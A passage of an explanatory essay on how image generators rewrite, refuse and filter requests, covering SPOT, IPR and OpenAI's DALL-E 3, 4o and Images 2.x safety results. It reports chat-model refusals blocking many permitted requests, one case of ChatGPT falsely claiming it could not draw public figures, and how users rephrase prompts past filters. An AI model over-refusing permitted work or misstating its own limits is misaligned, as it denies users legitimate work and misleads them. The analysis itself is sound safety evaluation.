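The distance is the angle between numerical representations of the two texts, and the second term is zero if the estimated risk is within the limit. The original prompt is always among the candidates, and its distance from itself is zero, so the system selects it whenever the language model's risk estimate is within the limit. Otherwise, the system searches for better candidates over several steps, then has the generator draw the best one and a vision model check the picture. If the picture fails, the process starts over.

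The picture check matters because the objective alone would favor a visual synonym that stays close to the original text. Generating a picture for every candidate would be slow, so SPOT does this only for the winning candidate.

Lee and colleagues compared SPOT with many other defences. These are their results for the rewriters on a version of Stable Diffusion, with I2P as the unsafe prompts and ordinary photo captions as the harmless ones:

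| Rewriter | Inappropriate pictures from I2P | Match between pictures and harmless captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 33.42 |
| POSI | 15% | 28.49 |
| IPR | 8% | 30.10 |
| SPOT | 6% | 33.36 |

The last column shows how the trained rewriters affected images made from harmless captions. POSI and IPR both made the images match the captions noticeably less well, while SPOT left the match almost unchanged. IPR and SPOT showed a similar pattern on two other generators. Methods usually do well in comparisons run by their own designers, but IPR's loss of fidelity is consistent with its low rate of "keep" decisions.

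If no picture passes SPOT's check within the allowed number of attempts, SPOT returns the last one anyway, which would be a weakness in a product. A company could easily block that picture instead, but it would then have to count refusals among the method's drawbacks.

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to monitor an image while the generator is still making it and to produce a safe image from an unsafe prompt.

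### Users who try again

All these safety results come from fixed lists of prompts, so they don't cover users who see a tamer picture than they wanted and try different words. Participants in the copying experiment had no special training, but they could see their results and got closer to their targets over ten attempts. Someone who wanted a forbidden picture could presumably learn in the same way. Researchers searching for prompts that get past image generators' safeguards have repeatedly found them. *SafeText* includes such prompts in its tests, which makes those tests a better guide to what a determined user could do than I2P alone.

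The experiments also leave out conversation. On their second attempt, many of Jahani and colleagues' participants wrote as if the model retained their first prompt, although the researchers had told them it didn't, and their scores dipped. People evidently expect to build on an earlier request. In ChatGPT they can, so a rewriter has to detect when a series of innocent changes adds up to something prohibited. IPR would be poorly equipped for this because, to make training more efficient, its designers gave it only the original prompt and the latest picture, not the rewrites it had already tried.

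Deployed products have received much less testing. He and colleagues got DALL-E 3 to produce some copyrighted characters by describing them, and IPR's designers show a few examples in which its pictures became safer over several rounds. Neither study measured how often a rewriter helped alongside a product's own filters. If an output filter already catches most of the pictures a rewriter would have prevented, the rewriter adds little safety, but it may still turn refusals into usable pictures. OpenAI has since published layer-by-layer figures for its own products, but the open experiments mostly tested rewriters on generators without such layers.

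## March 2025: image generation moves into the chat model

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's default image generator with one that it said was part of the chat model GPT-4o itself. It began offering the new generator to free and paying users that day, and DALL-E remained available through a separate version of ChatGPT. OpenAI reports in *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) that over 130 million people made more than 700 million pictures in the first week.

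OpenAI kept the tool call, and its chat models still rewrite prompts for developers who use the image tool, although a model that both reads the request and draws the picture shouldn't need another model to write its prompts. But OpenAI no longer listed rewriting among its safeguards.

### Autoregressive and diffusion models

DALL-E 3 was a diffusion model, so it started from noise and refined the whole picture at once. An autoregressive model instead produces a sequence one item at a time, basing each new item on the earlier ones. Language models write text this way, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a picture, a token represents a piece of visual information. OpenAI tells developers that its image models before GPT Image 2 first produce image tokens, 1,056 for a medium-quality square picture and 4,160 for a high-quality one.

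The conversation and any uploaded pictures can be part of the same sequence, so they can influence the new picture directly. DALL-E 3 received only a prompt, so ChatGPT had to describe Willison's whole Muppet scene again to add bow ties. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) gives the example of a video game character who keeps the same appearance while the user refines the design over several messages.

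OpenAI has not published the full design, and GPT-4o may combine both methods. In *GPT-ImgEval*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 pictures with each of two kinds of generator, only one of which used diffusion, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier consistently put GPT-4o's pictures in the diffusion group. The researchers also point to a picture released by OpenAI, a kind of hidden joke, showing tokens passing through a transformer (the type of network behind language models) and then through diffusion before becoming pixels.

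*VTBench* (2025) argues that GPT-4o is autoregressive, without diffusion, partly because it turns unreadable text in a picture into coherent words even when the user asks for an exact copy. This suggests that a language model influences the picture, but a hybrid of the two designs would also contain one. The classifier result is inconclusive too, because the classifier had to choose between two groups and GPT-4o may belong to neither. OpenAI's own picture makes a hybrid somewhat more likely.

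In the hybrids that *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) describes, the autoregressive model processes the prompt and passes signals to the diffusion model as numbers rather than a sentence, in some designs straight from its internal calculations. A user could read the prompt that ChatGPT wrote for DALL-E 3, and a filter could search it for names. Neither can do much with the numbers, so safety checks have to examine the incoming request or the finished picture.

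### How much of the intermediary remained

OpenAI's system card for the new generator still describes both a chat model that can refuse to "trigger the image generation process" and filters that run after a call to the image tool. ChatGPT was therefore still making tool calls. An unofficial copy of its instructions, dated 27 March 2025, lists a prompt among the tool's inputs.

This makes early tests of the new model harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4o prompts that require some knowledge, such as "Octopus behavior when facing danger", for which a good picture shows the octopus releasing ink. GPT-4o scored 0.80 overall on this benchmark, while the best separate image generator scored 0.50. The researchers attribute the lead to GPT-4o's knowledge of the world. But they had to submit their prompts through ChatGPT's website, because OpenAI did not yet offer an API for the new generator.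 The chat model could have added the ink to the prompt in its tool call, much as it used to expand prompts for DALL-E 3. The score therefore doesn't show whether the knowledge came from the chat model or the image generator.

OpenAI gave developers access in April, under the name gpt-image-1, through the same interface that it had used for DALL-E. Willison (2025) had expected to find it in one of the chat interfaces, since GPT-4o could now produce pictures as well as text. OpenAI later added that route too. The two routes differ in whether a chat model writes the prompt:

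| Route | Who writes the final prompt | Where it can be read |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | The chat model | By opening the picture |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | GPT-4, from the developer's text | In `revised_prompt` |
| A GPT Image model, called directly | Apparently the developer | OpenAI returns no revised prompt |
| A GPT Image model, called by a chat model through the API | The chat model | In `revised_prompt` |
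| ChatGPT in April 2026, according to a leaked copy of its instructions | Nobody, since the chat model leaves the field empty | Nowhere |

OpenAI's API reference, *Images*, describes `revised_prompt` as a field for models that support revision. The field is absent from direct calls, so a hidden revision is unlikely, though still possible.

The other route still uses the old arrangement, with newer models. A sample request in OpenAI's guide uses GPT-6 Astra for the conversation and GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst for the picture, and developers pay for both. The request is for a cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf", which could put the scarf on either animal. The revised prompt puts it on the otter. This helps if the developer meant the otter and is a mistake otherwise, but the developer can see the change in the response. OpenAI gives "improved performance" as the reason for the revision and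 does not mention policy.

### When the request contains a photograph

Willison tests image models by uploading a photograph of himself and asking for a selfie with a bear. GPT-4o produced a bear and a clearly recognisable Willison, though it mangled the writing on his T-shirt and gave him a second earphone.

Yan and colleagues found similar changes even when they asked for none. GPT-4o sometimes cropped the edges of a picture or altered its proportions, and it sharpened a blurry picture that they had asked it to return unchanged. ChatGPT had a brush for marking the area to edit, but GPT-4o redrew the whole picture anyway. Users had similar trouble when they asked for their prompts to be passed on verbatim. A developer could compare the original prompt with the revised one, but someone who uploads a photograph has to look for the differences.

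Uploaded photographs also get around name replacement, which had been the most useful edit for protecting people. "Turn this into a selfie with a bear" contains no name, and rewriting it would not hide the person's identity, which is in the photograph. This would be a good reason for OpenAI's decision to drop rewriting from its safeguards, though OpenAI doesn't cite it.

OpenAI lists three features of the model that bring new risks. The first is the ability to transform uploaded images. OpenAI warns that, without controls, the model could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them. The second is photorealism. The third is the model's skill at following detailed instructions and drawing text and diagrams, which could be misused to make plans for weapons.

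### The new safety stack

OpenAI's cards for the two generators describe these safeguards around the image model:

| Point in the process | DALL-E 3, October 2023 | 4o image generation, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Refusals | Refusals |
| Incoming text | Classifiers and blocklists | Classifiers, after the tool call |
| Rewriting | Removes names and brands, adds attributes to vague descriptions | Not listed |
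| Uploaded pictures | Not listed | Classifiers |
| Finished picture | Classifiers, including one for sexual content | Classifiers for child sexual abuse material, and a reasoning monitor |
| Younger users | Not listed | Stricter limits for users thought to be under 18 |

The reasoning monitor resembles the one OpenAI later used in ChatGPT Images 2.5. The 2023 filter for sexual content could only give a picture a score. A monitor that reasons can in principle distinguish a hateful symbol in a history lesson from the same symbol on a recruitment poster, as OpenAI's new policy required. According to the launch post, the reasoning model works directly from written safety rules and helped staff find ambiguities in them before launch. The post describes moderation of both incoming text and finished pictures, but the card mentions the monitor only for finished pictures, so the monitor's exact role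 at launch is a little unclear.

OpenAI handled each of the rewriter's old tasks differently. It began to allow most pictures of public figures, so their names no longer needed replacing. It used training to try to vary the people in pictures. It added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist, whereas it had previously told ChatGPT to replace the artist's name with adjectives. The new rule was narrower than the leaked one from November 2023, which also covered studios and anyone who had worked since 1912. A journalist at GZERO Media, for example, had no trouble turning himself into a Studio Ghibli character.

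OpenAI's most elaborate protections were for children. It checked uploads against known abuse images using software from Thorn, a child protection organisation, and used a classifier to look for new ones. At launch it also prohibited edits to realistic pictures of children, which it enforced with a classifier that sorted uploads into realistic children, realistic adults and pictures with no realistic person. In a test with close to 4,000 pictures, this classifier recognised 97% of the realistic children. But one in five of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else, and it failed to label about 22% of the realistic adults as adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. As a result, some young-looking adults can't edit their own photographs, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

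### What chat-model refusals added

OpenAI tested the new safety stack with and without refusals by the chat model. It never published a comparison like this for its 2023 instruction to remove names.

It used three sets of test requests. For the first, outside red teamers tried to get around the safeguards, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. A model wrote the second set, which also had thousands of conversations, some with uploaded pictures. The third consisted of text prompts meant to reflect real use. OpenAI measured how often the system avoided producing a prohibited picture, and how often it avoided refusing a permitted request:

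| Test requests | No prohibited picture, filters only | No prohibited picture, with refusals | Permitted request not refused, filters only | Permitted request not refused, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Automated red teaming | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the red teamers' conversations, the chat model's refusals reduced failures by more than a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but wrongly refused requests rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. If the set had contained equal numbers of prohibited and permitted requests, the chat model would have blocked about five permitted requests for every prohibited picture it prevented. OpenAI doesn't give the actual numbers, so the true ratio could be quite different. The trade-off was worse on the model-written conversations, with a smaller gain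 in safety and nearly as many additional refusals.

Refusals made little difference to either measure on the real-world prompts. This may be because a chat model's main advantage over a filter is that it sees the whole conversation, and OpenAI describes this set only as text prompts. The high scores in the last two columns suggest that the set also contained few permitted requests that looked suspicious enough to refuse.

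Oddly, the real-world set has the lowest safety scores, although nobody wrote its prompts to defeat the safeguards. Its rate of prohibited pictures, nearly 7%, more plausibly applies to requests on sensitive subjects than to all requests. OpenAI calls the set representative of actual use, but it chose the examples from across its safety categories. If the rate applied to all requests, the first week alone would have produced over 45 million prohibited pictures.

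The results also varied by subject. These are OpenAI's figures for the red teamers' conversations:

| Subject | Examples | No prohibited picture, without and with refusals | Permitted request not refused, without and with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, abusive or hateful pictures | 1,266 | 91.4% to 95.2% | 91.7% to 79.5% |
| Erotic pictures | 364 | 97.1% to 97.9% | 91.2% to 88.4% |
| Instructions for illegal activities | 25 | 99.9% to 99.9% | 95.9% to 95.9% |

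Refusals had both their largest benefit and their largest drawback on requests involving violence and hate. They prevented almost half of the remaining prohibited pictures, but the system also turned away one permitted request in five. OpenAI's policy on these subjects depends heavily on context. It generally allows violence in art and fiction but not realistic gore in certain contexts, and it allows hateful symbols in education or criticism but not in propaganda. OpenAI had deliberately become more permissive about borderline cases than with DALL-E. The chat model was evidently still stricter than the new policy, and it screened requests before there was a picture.

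The last row covers only 25 examples, which is too few to support any conclusion. They can't give a score of 99.9% unless OpenAI ran them many times or calculated the score in some other way. An automatic grader judged all these results, and OpenAI doesn't report how often it was wrong.

We can't learn anything about rewriting from this comparison, because OpenAI doesn't describe what text the image tool received in either condition. If the chat model rewrote prompts in both, any benefit is already included in the "filters only" figures.

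Those figures are probably a better guide for developers who call the image model directly, because their requests don't specify a chat model that could refuse them. In April, OpenAI said gpt-image-1 used the same guardrails as ChatGPT, but it also let developers choose a less restrictive filter setting called "low".

OpenAI advises developers not to resend a blocked request unchanged. In its sample code, when a request for a poster humiliating a coworker is blocked, the user gets a suggestion to remove the abusive language and focus on neutral visual details. The user sees the suggested change and can accept or ignore it. OpenAI tells developers the broad category, such as harassment, but not the classifier's score.

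### From a ban on public figures to an opt-out

One of the launch pictures, made from a prompt that named Karl Marx, showed him hurrying through the car park of an American shopping mall with bags full of luxury goods. Under the leaked instructions of October 2023, ChatGPT would have had to replace his name with a generic description, and the picture would no longer have worked as a joke.

OpenAI had tried to prevent DALL-E from drawing any public figure, but it now allowed pictures of adult public figures, with the same limits it placed on edits to realistic photographs of people. It would still try to block realistic pictures of public figures who were minors, and pictures that broke its rules on violence, hate, erotic content or illegal activities. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI expected the change to help with education, history, satire and political speech.

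Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the decision that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang wrote that OpenAI was replacing blanket refusals with a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. A ban on public figures requires a company to decide who is "important enough" to count as one, while an opt-out list leaves the decision to the people concerned. Jang also argued that broad restrictions are the easiest choice for a company because it rarely notices what they prevent, such as a harmless joke or a use that nobody there had imagined.

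Some earlier refusals had been insulting. The model had refused to make a person in a picture look heavier or give them more Asian-looking eyes, as though being heavy or Asian were offensive. Jang expected people to accuse OpenAI of lowering its standards and thought this unfair to the staff who had researched and debated the policy. Their care is a reason to take the policy seriously, but it isn't evidence of the policy's results. OpenAI published no comparison of the harm under the old and new rules.

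The opt-out puts the work on the person who might be harmed. Politicians have to fill in a form, according to *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that they seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. OpenAI doesn't explain in its card how the system recognises someone on the list. If it matches names, users could get around it by hinting at who they mean, as testers did with the old blocklists in 2023.

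An opt-out list is even less useful to people who aren't famous. One reader asked Jang about opt-outs for "normal" figures. GPT-4o presumably couldn't draw most private people from their names, but a user could upload a classmate's photograph. OpenAI conceded that users might find ways to bully someone that only the victim would recognise, and offered a way to report abuse afterwards.

OpenAI chose a different default for video. Its Sora app, released later in 2025, was supposed to show real people only if they had made their likeness available. When CJR asked about the difference, OpenAI pointed to its statement that "hyperrealistic video and audio" raise concerns about likeness, misuse and deception. But OpenAI had named photorealism as a new risk of 4o's still pictures too. An opt-in rule for pictures would have protected people who had never heard of the form, but it would also have ruled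 out most political satire, since few politicians would opt in.

In practice, ChatGPT was stricter than the policy suggested. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. ChatGPT drew about half of them, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. Grok allowed all 15, and Meta's assistant declined only Taylor Swift. The Columbia Journalism Review article doesn't establish why ChatGPT refused the others. Those people may have opted out, or the chat model may have been too cautious about a protest. Anika Collier Navaroli, a Tow Center fellow who used to work in content moderation, worried more about the pictures and videos the companies allowed, because they normalized something that would be "really bad when used in malicious ways".

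GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* reports that when the journalist asked for a cartoon of Donald Trump, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't create or edit images of real people, including public figures. OpenAI had just announced that it could. The explanation was wrong even if Trump had opted out, but a user who hadn't read the system card would have had no reason to doubt it. ChatGPT then suggested a fictional or stylised character instead, which is roughly what the DALL-E 3 rewriter would have substituted without asking.

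## 2026: reasoning models transform requests and check images

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026. Like the DALL-E 3 rewriter, it can answer a forbidden request with a permitted picture. OpenAI gave the older rewriter written instructions to make this substitution, but trained the new model to make it.

This applies to only one of the product's two modes. In instant mode, ChatGPT draws the picture directly. In thinking mode, it first reasons about the request and plans the composition. It can also search the web and produce up to eight matching pictures from one prompt. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that every ChatGPT user got instant mode, but only subscribers got thinking mode, with plans starting at $20 a month. OpenAI called Images 2.0 a "generalist model" and declined to say whether it used diffusion, so its design remained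 uncertain, as its predecessor GPT-4o's had been.

OpenAI writes that it trained the thinking model to "safely transform" adversarial requests instead of producing what they ask for. In what it calls a safe completion, the model changes a harmful request into a permissible one and carries that out. OpenAI gives no examples for pictures, but a request for a gory battlefield might produce one with smoke and stretchers and no visible wounds. OpenAI also uses the term for its chat models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its safety card for two of them, has a section on safe completions and another on safe completions for users under 18.

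### Learned and instructed changes

OpenAI could change what the DALL-E 3 rewriter did by editing a line of its instructions. To change a learned tendency, it would have to retrain the model or add instructions. A learned tendency also can't leak the way instructions can, because it isn't written down as text.

Training should help most with requests that no rule anticipated. A rule about names did not stop testers who hinted at a public figure without naming one. A model that has learned from examples which pictures to avoid might recognise the hint. It might also miss a hint that is obvious to a person, and there would be no written rule to explain why.

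A learned tendency may also be harder for users to override. In the DALL-E 3 service, one sentence from a developer was often enough to make GPT-4 leave a prompt nearly unchanged. Thinking mode doesn't depend on a single instruction in this way, but it still produced 464 pictures that broke policy in OpenAI's test.

Users could read a DALL-E 3 rewrite by opening the picture's prompt, but they may learn less about a safe completion. OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 doesn't mention telling users when thinking mode has changed their request, and there may be no rewritten prompt to open. A user who wanted gore will notice that it is missing, but can more easily overlook smaller changes.

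The card also doesn't measure how much of the original request survives. Lee and colleagues proved that making a prompt's pictures safer on average requires changing what the generator produces, but users care how large that change is. If a user asks for a battle scene, a battlefield without wounds is much closer to the request than a meadow, but OpenAI would count both as safe.

### How 0.9% and 0.8% of the pictures got through

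OpenAI tested instant and thinking modes with 3,112 prompts it had written to provoke prohibited pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times and went by the consensus. In instant mode, 685 pictures broke policy, or 22.0%. Thinking mode produced so few of these on the first run that OpenAI ran the prompts again to get a larger sample. In 6,944 attempts, it produced 464 violating pictures, or 6.7%.

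OpenAI then worked out which of the violating pictures its safeguards would have stopped. The prompt check assesses the request, and the image check uses a reasoning model to assess the finished picture. OpenAI gives totals for each check and the number that only the prompt check caught, from which the other rows follow:

| Violating pictures | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
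| Caught only by the image check | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Total | 685 | 464 |

The share of all pictures that got through is the share that broke policy multiplied by the share of those that both checks missed:

instant mode: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.9%

thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.8%

Thinking mode made 70% fewer violating pictures per attempt than instant mode, but the checks missed more than three times the share of them, which almost cancelled the gain. If the checks had worked as well as in instant mode, they would have missed about 18 of the 464 violating pictures instead of 58, and the missed ones would have made up only 0.3% of all pictures.

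OpenAI doesn't explain why the checks did worse. Most likely, thinking mode had already dealt with the obvious requests. Those that still led to a violating picture were probably subtle or borderline, and the checks could miss the violations for the same reasons the thinking model did.

A second possibility is that thinking mode sometimes made the wording milder without making the picture safe, as the old rewriter could. That would hurt the prompt check most, and its detection rate did fall further. It dropped from 77% to 48%, while the image check's rate dropped from 87% to 77%. But the card doesn't specify whether the prompt check received the user's words or a later version, so this is only a guess.

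Safe completions probably reduced blocks more than failures. The checks would have blocked violating pictures in 21% of attempts in instant mode and 6% in thinking mode. In most of the other attempts, the user would have received a safe picture. Some people would find this more useful than an error message and would have less reason to keep rephrasing the request. Thinking mode was for subscribers, so users on the free plan had to rely on the checks.

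OpenAI credits safe completions for the drop from 22.0% to 6.7%. But the modes also differ in that thinking mode plans and searches the web, which could have changed some pictures.

#### Harmless pictures

The April figures show how many violating images the checks caught but not how many harmless ones they would have blocked, so a check that blocked everything would get a perfect score. OpenAI's 2025 card for 4o image generation did include figures for permitted requests, and they showed that the chat model's refusals blocked many of them.

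A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *API Issue*, describes what may be an unnecessary block. A developer used `gpt-image-2`, the API version of Images 2.0, with the less restrictive filter setting. The prompt described a surreal television aerobics show with two hosts in goth make-up, black leotards and platform boots. The error message listed the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual", so the request had passed the input checks and the system had rejected the finished picture.

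According to the thread's title, ChatGPT always succeeded where the API refused. The chat model may have toned down the scene before asking for the picture, or ChatGPT's filters may have used a different threshold. The developer could tell from the error message that the picture had caused the block, but not what in the picture was wrong.

### Whether the two checks fail together

A second check adds little if it misses the same pictures as the first. In OpenAI's test, the image check missed 87 of the 685 violating pictures from instant mode, and the prompt check missed 156. If their failures were independent, the expected number of pictures that both missed would be:

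685 × (87 ÷ 685) × (156 ÷ 685) ≈ 20

The actual number was 27. In thinking mode, the image check missed 107 of 464 pictures and the prompt check missed 242:

464 × (107 ÷ 464) × (242 ÷ 464) ≈ 56

The actual number here was 58. If the misses had overlapped completely, both checks would have missed 87 pictures in instant mode and 107 in thinking mode, so the misses were much closer to independent than to completely overlapping.

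The product checks the prompt first and the image second. In instant mode, the prompt check would stop 529 requests before generation and leave 156 violating pictures for the image check. The image check caught 129 of these, or 83%, slightly below its 87% for all violating pictures. In thinking mode, it caught 76% of the violating pictures left by the prompt check and 77% of all violating pictures.

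The seven extra misses in instant mode could be due to chance. According to a chi-squared test, a discrepancy at least this large would occur about 5% of the time under independence. The thinking-mode figures show no sign of dependence, but OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once, so a single difficult prompt could have contributed several misses.

Differences between kinds of request could also explain a small overlap. If both checks are good at recognising sexual pictures and worse at recognising instructions for a crime, they will both miss the same request more often than their overall rates predict, even if they fail independently within each category. OpenAI didn't break down the April results by category.

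These results are encouraging, particularly because the two checks may be closely related. OpenAI doesn't say whether the prompt figure covers its separate text classifiers or the reasoning monitor, which also checks the finished image. Even if one model performs both checks, it has different evidence each time.

The calculation has two limitations. The counts include only pictures that the grader recognised as violating, so the 27 and the 58 exclude any violating picture that the grader and both checks missed. The calculation is also based on a fixed list of prompts, so it doesn't account for a user who adapts after each block.

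### Images 2.5 on a new test

OpenAI published the card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026. There are two versions of the model, called Sunburst and Flare, and OpenAI compared them with Images 2.0 on the same set of adversarial prompts:

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
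| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Sunburst's rate of unsafe pictures (1.09%) is a third lower than that of Images 2.0 (1.64%), but neither new model's difference from Images 2.0 is statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes, and there can't have been many of these. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but its percentages for each category suggest roughly 3,000, so the difference between Sunburst and Images 2.0 would be about 16 pictures.

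Some of the apparent improvements in single categories are even less certain. The extremism rate fell from 2.56% to zero, but all the extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts. If the set was that size, the drop amounts to one image.

The increase in safe pictures is better established. Both new models drew them significantly more often than Images 2.0 did, and the system blocked fewer requests. OpenAI didn't correct for the large number of comparisons it made. It also doesn't say why more pictures were safe or mention safe completions in the card, so the models may have transformed more requests or just drawn something less explicit.

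#### Why April's figures are not a baseline

The results in the two cards probably can't be compared directly. For Images 2.0, 0.9% or 0.8% of pictures got through in April, depending on the mode, and 1.64% in September, which suggests that the test had changed. The other September rates, 1.09% and 1.41%, are also higher than April's, but they don't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models had become less safe. OpenAI warns that its September findings apply only to that set of prompts and those versions of the models and safeguards.

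The cards also count different things. In April, OpenAI counted generated pictures and calculated what each check would have caught, while in September it sorted prompts by their final result. OpenAI doesn't say whether the September figures for Images 2.0 come from instant mode, thinking mode or both. The only fair comparison between the models is therefore September's, which shows no clear change in how often unsafe pictures get through.

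#### Blocks do more of the work in some categories

The September results by subject are more revealing than the totals. These are some of OpenAI's figures for Sunburst:

| Subject of the prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
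| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

Few of the sexual prompts led to a safe picture, so the product depended almost entirely on blocks. Nine in ten political prompts led to a safe picture, which left much less for the checks to block. But a high rate of safe pictures doesn't guarantee a low rate of unsafe ones. Wrongdoing prompts led to safe pictures nearly as often as hate prompts did, but led to unsafe ones about eight times as often.

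This could be because wrongdoing is harder to recognise in a picture than nudity, which a check can identify from the image alone. A diagram may look innocent unless the check can interpret what it explains.

OpenAI's "other" category makes it hard to judge how well the system protects real people, because it includes religious figures, religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards as well as fabricated or compromising pictures of real people. The 1.64% could come mostly from any one of these groups.

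### Checks that read pictures and edits together

For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a check that analyzes uploaded pictures together with their prompts to detect malicious edits. Checking each separately can miss such edits, because a request to remove a jacket is harmless if the photograph shows a coat stand but may not be if it shows a person. OpenAI also says that a language model performs the first check on a request, whereas the April card referred to classifiers.

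Image checks now have to cover the information in a picture as well as what it depicts. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI tried to make it produce infographics and other images that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as toxins. A bioweapons expert found that a limited number were accurate enough to help. OpenAI therefore applied a biological safety policy to all the model's inputs and outputs, and tested its monitor on 772 pictures of this kind. OpenAI reports that the monitor did about as well as similar systems it uses for text, but gives no error rates.

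For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted the tests of biological and cyber knowledge that it uses on its language models. It told the image model to draw its working and final answer in a picture, then graded the answer. Neither version of the model reached the level that OpenAI treats as high risk, but the company kept the biological safeguards.

### Images 2.6

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, eight weeks after publishing the system card for Images 2.5. The new version is 50% faster and can make GIFs. Its system card, on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, covers safety evaluations, safeguards and capabilities.

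Animation is harder for an output filter to check than a still image, because the movement between two harmless frames can be sexual or violent, and a filter that examines frames separately could miss it. Faster generation shortens the wait between attempts, both for designers and for people trying to get past the filters.

### What Google publishes

Google's current image models, widely known as Nano Banana, belong to its Gemini family. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) describes a model that can produce text and images in the same response. In principle, a safe completion from such a model could include text explaining what it had changed, alongside the changed image.

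Google describes its safety work in more general terms than OpenAI does in its image cards. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the card for Nano Banana 2, the developers worked with internal safety and responsibility teams and used a range of evaluations and red teaming to improve the model and inform decisions. Readers can't estimate from this description how often a prohibited image gets through.

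Google does give safety figures for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model on which Flash-Lite Image is based. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* reports changes from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite of −21.7% for text answers to images and −1.18% for text answers to text. These figures can show whether the new model is better or worse than the previous one, but not how often either fails, and the tests don't cover the images a model generates.

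Outsiders can use OpenAI's counts to check how much a second layer adds, or to see that better behaviour in thinking mode coincided with worse detection. The counts aren't enough to rank the two companies, because that would require running the same prompts through both products and applying the same policy to the results.

Google's product announcements address an old complaint about rewriting, that the system makes changes nobody wanted. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, reports that Google began moving its image editor to a new model on 16 November 2026 and that the editor should now make fewer unrequested edits. On 8 December, Alessio and Segaran (2026), in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*, announced another model, which Google promotes for precise edits and for keeping characters consistent over several rounds.

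With Images 2.5, OpenAI also adopted SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, which it uses alongside standard metadata about a picture's origin. A watermark could help in disputes like the one that followed the Taylor Swift images, when nobody could establish which generator had made them, though it can't stop anyone from making a harmful picture.

### The retirement of DALL-E 3

Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on Azure on 4 March 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI released Images 2.0. Microsoft now directs customers to OpenAI's newer GPT Image models. Its page about the old rewriter still includes an example of the rewriter expanding the six-word prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" to 86 words, adding a setting sun, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier.

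OpenAI scheduled DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 for retirement on 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web. Microsoft's Bing Image Creator still offered DALL-E 3 that August.
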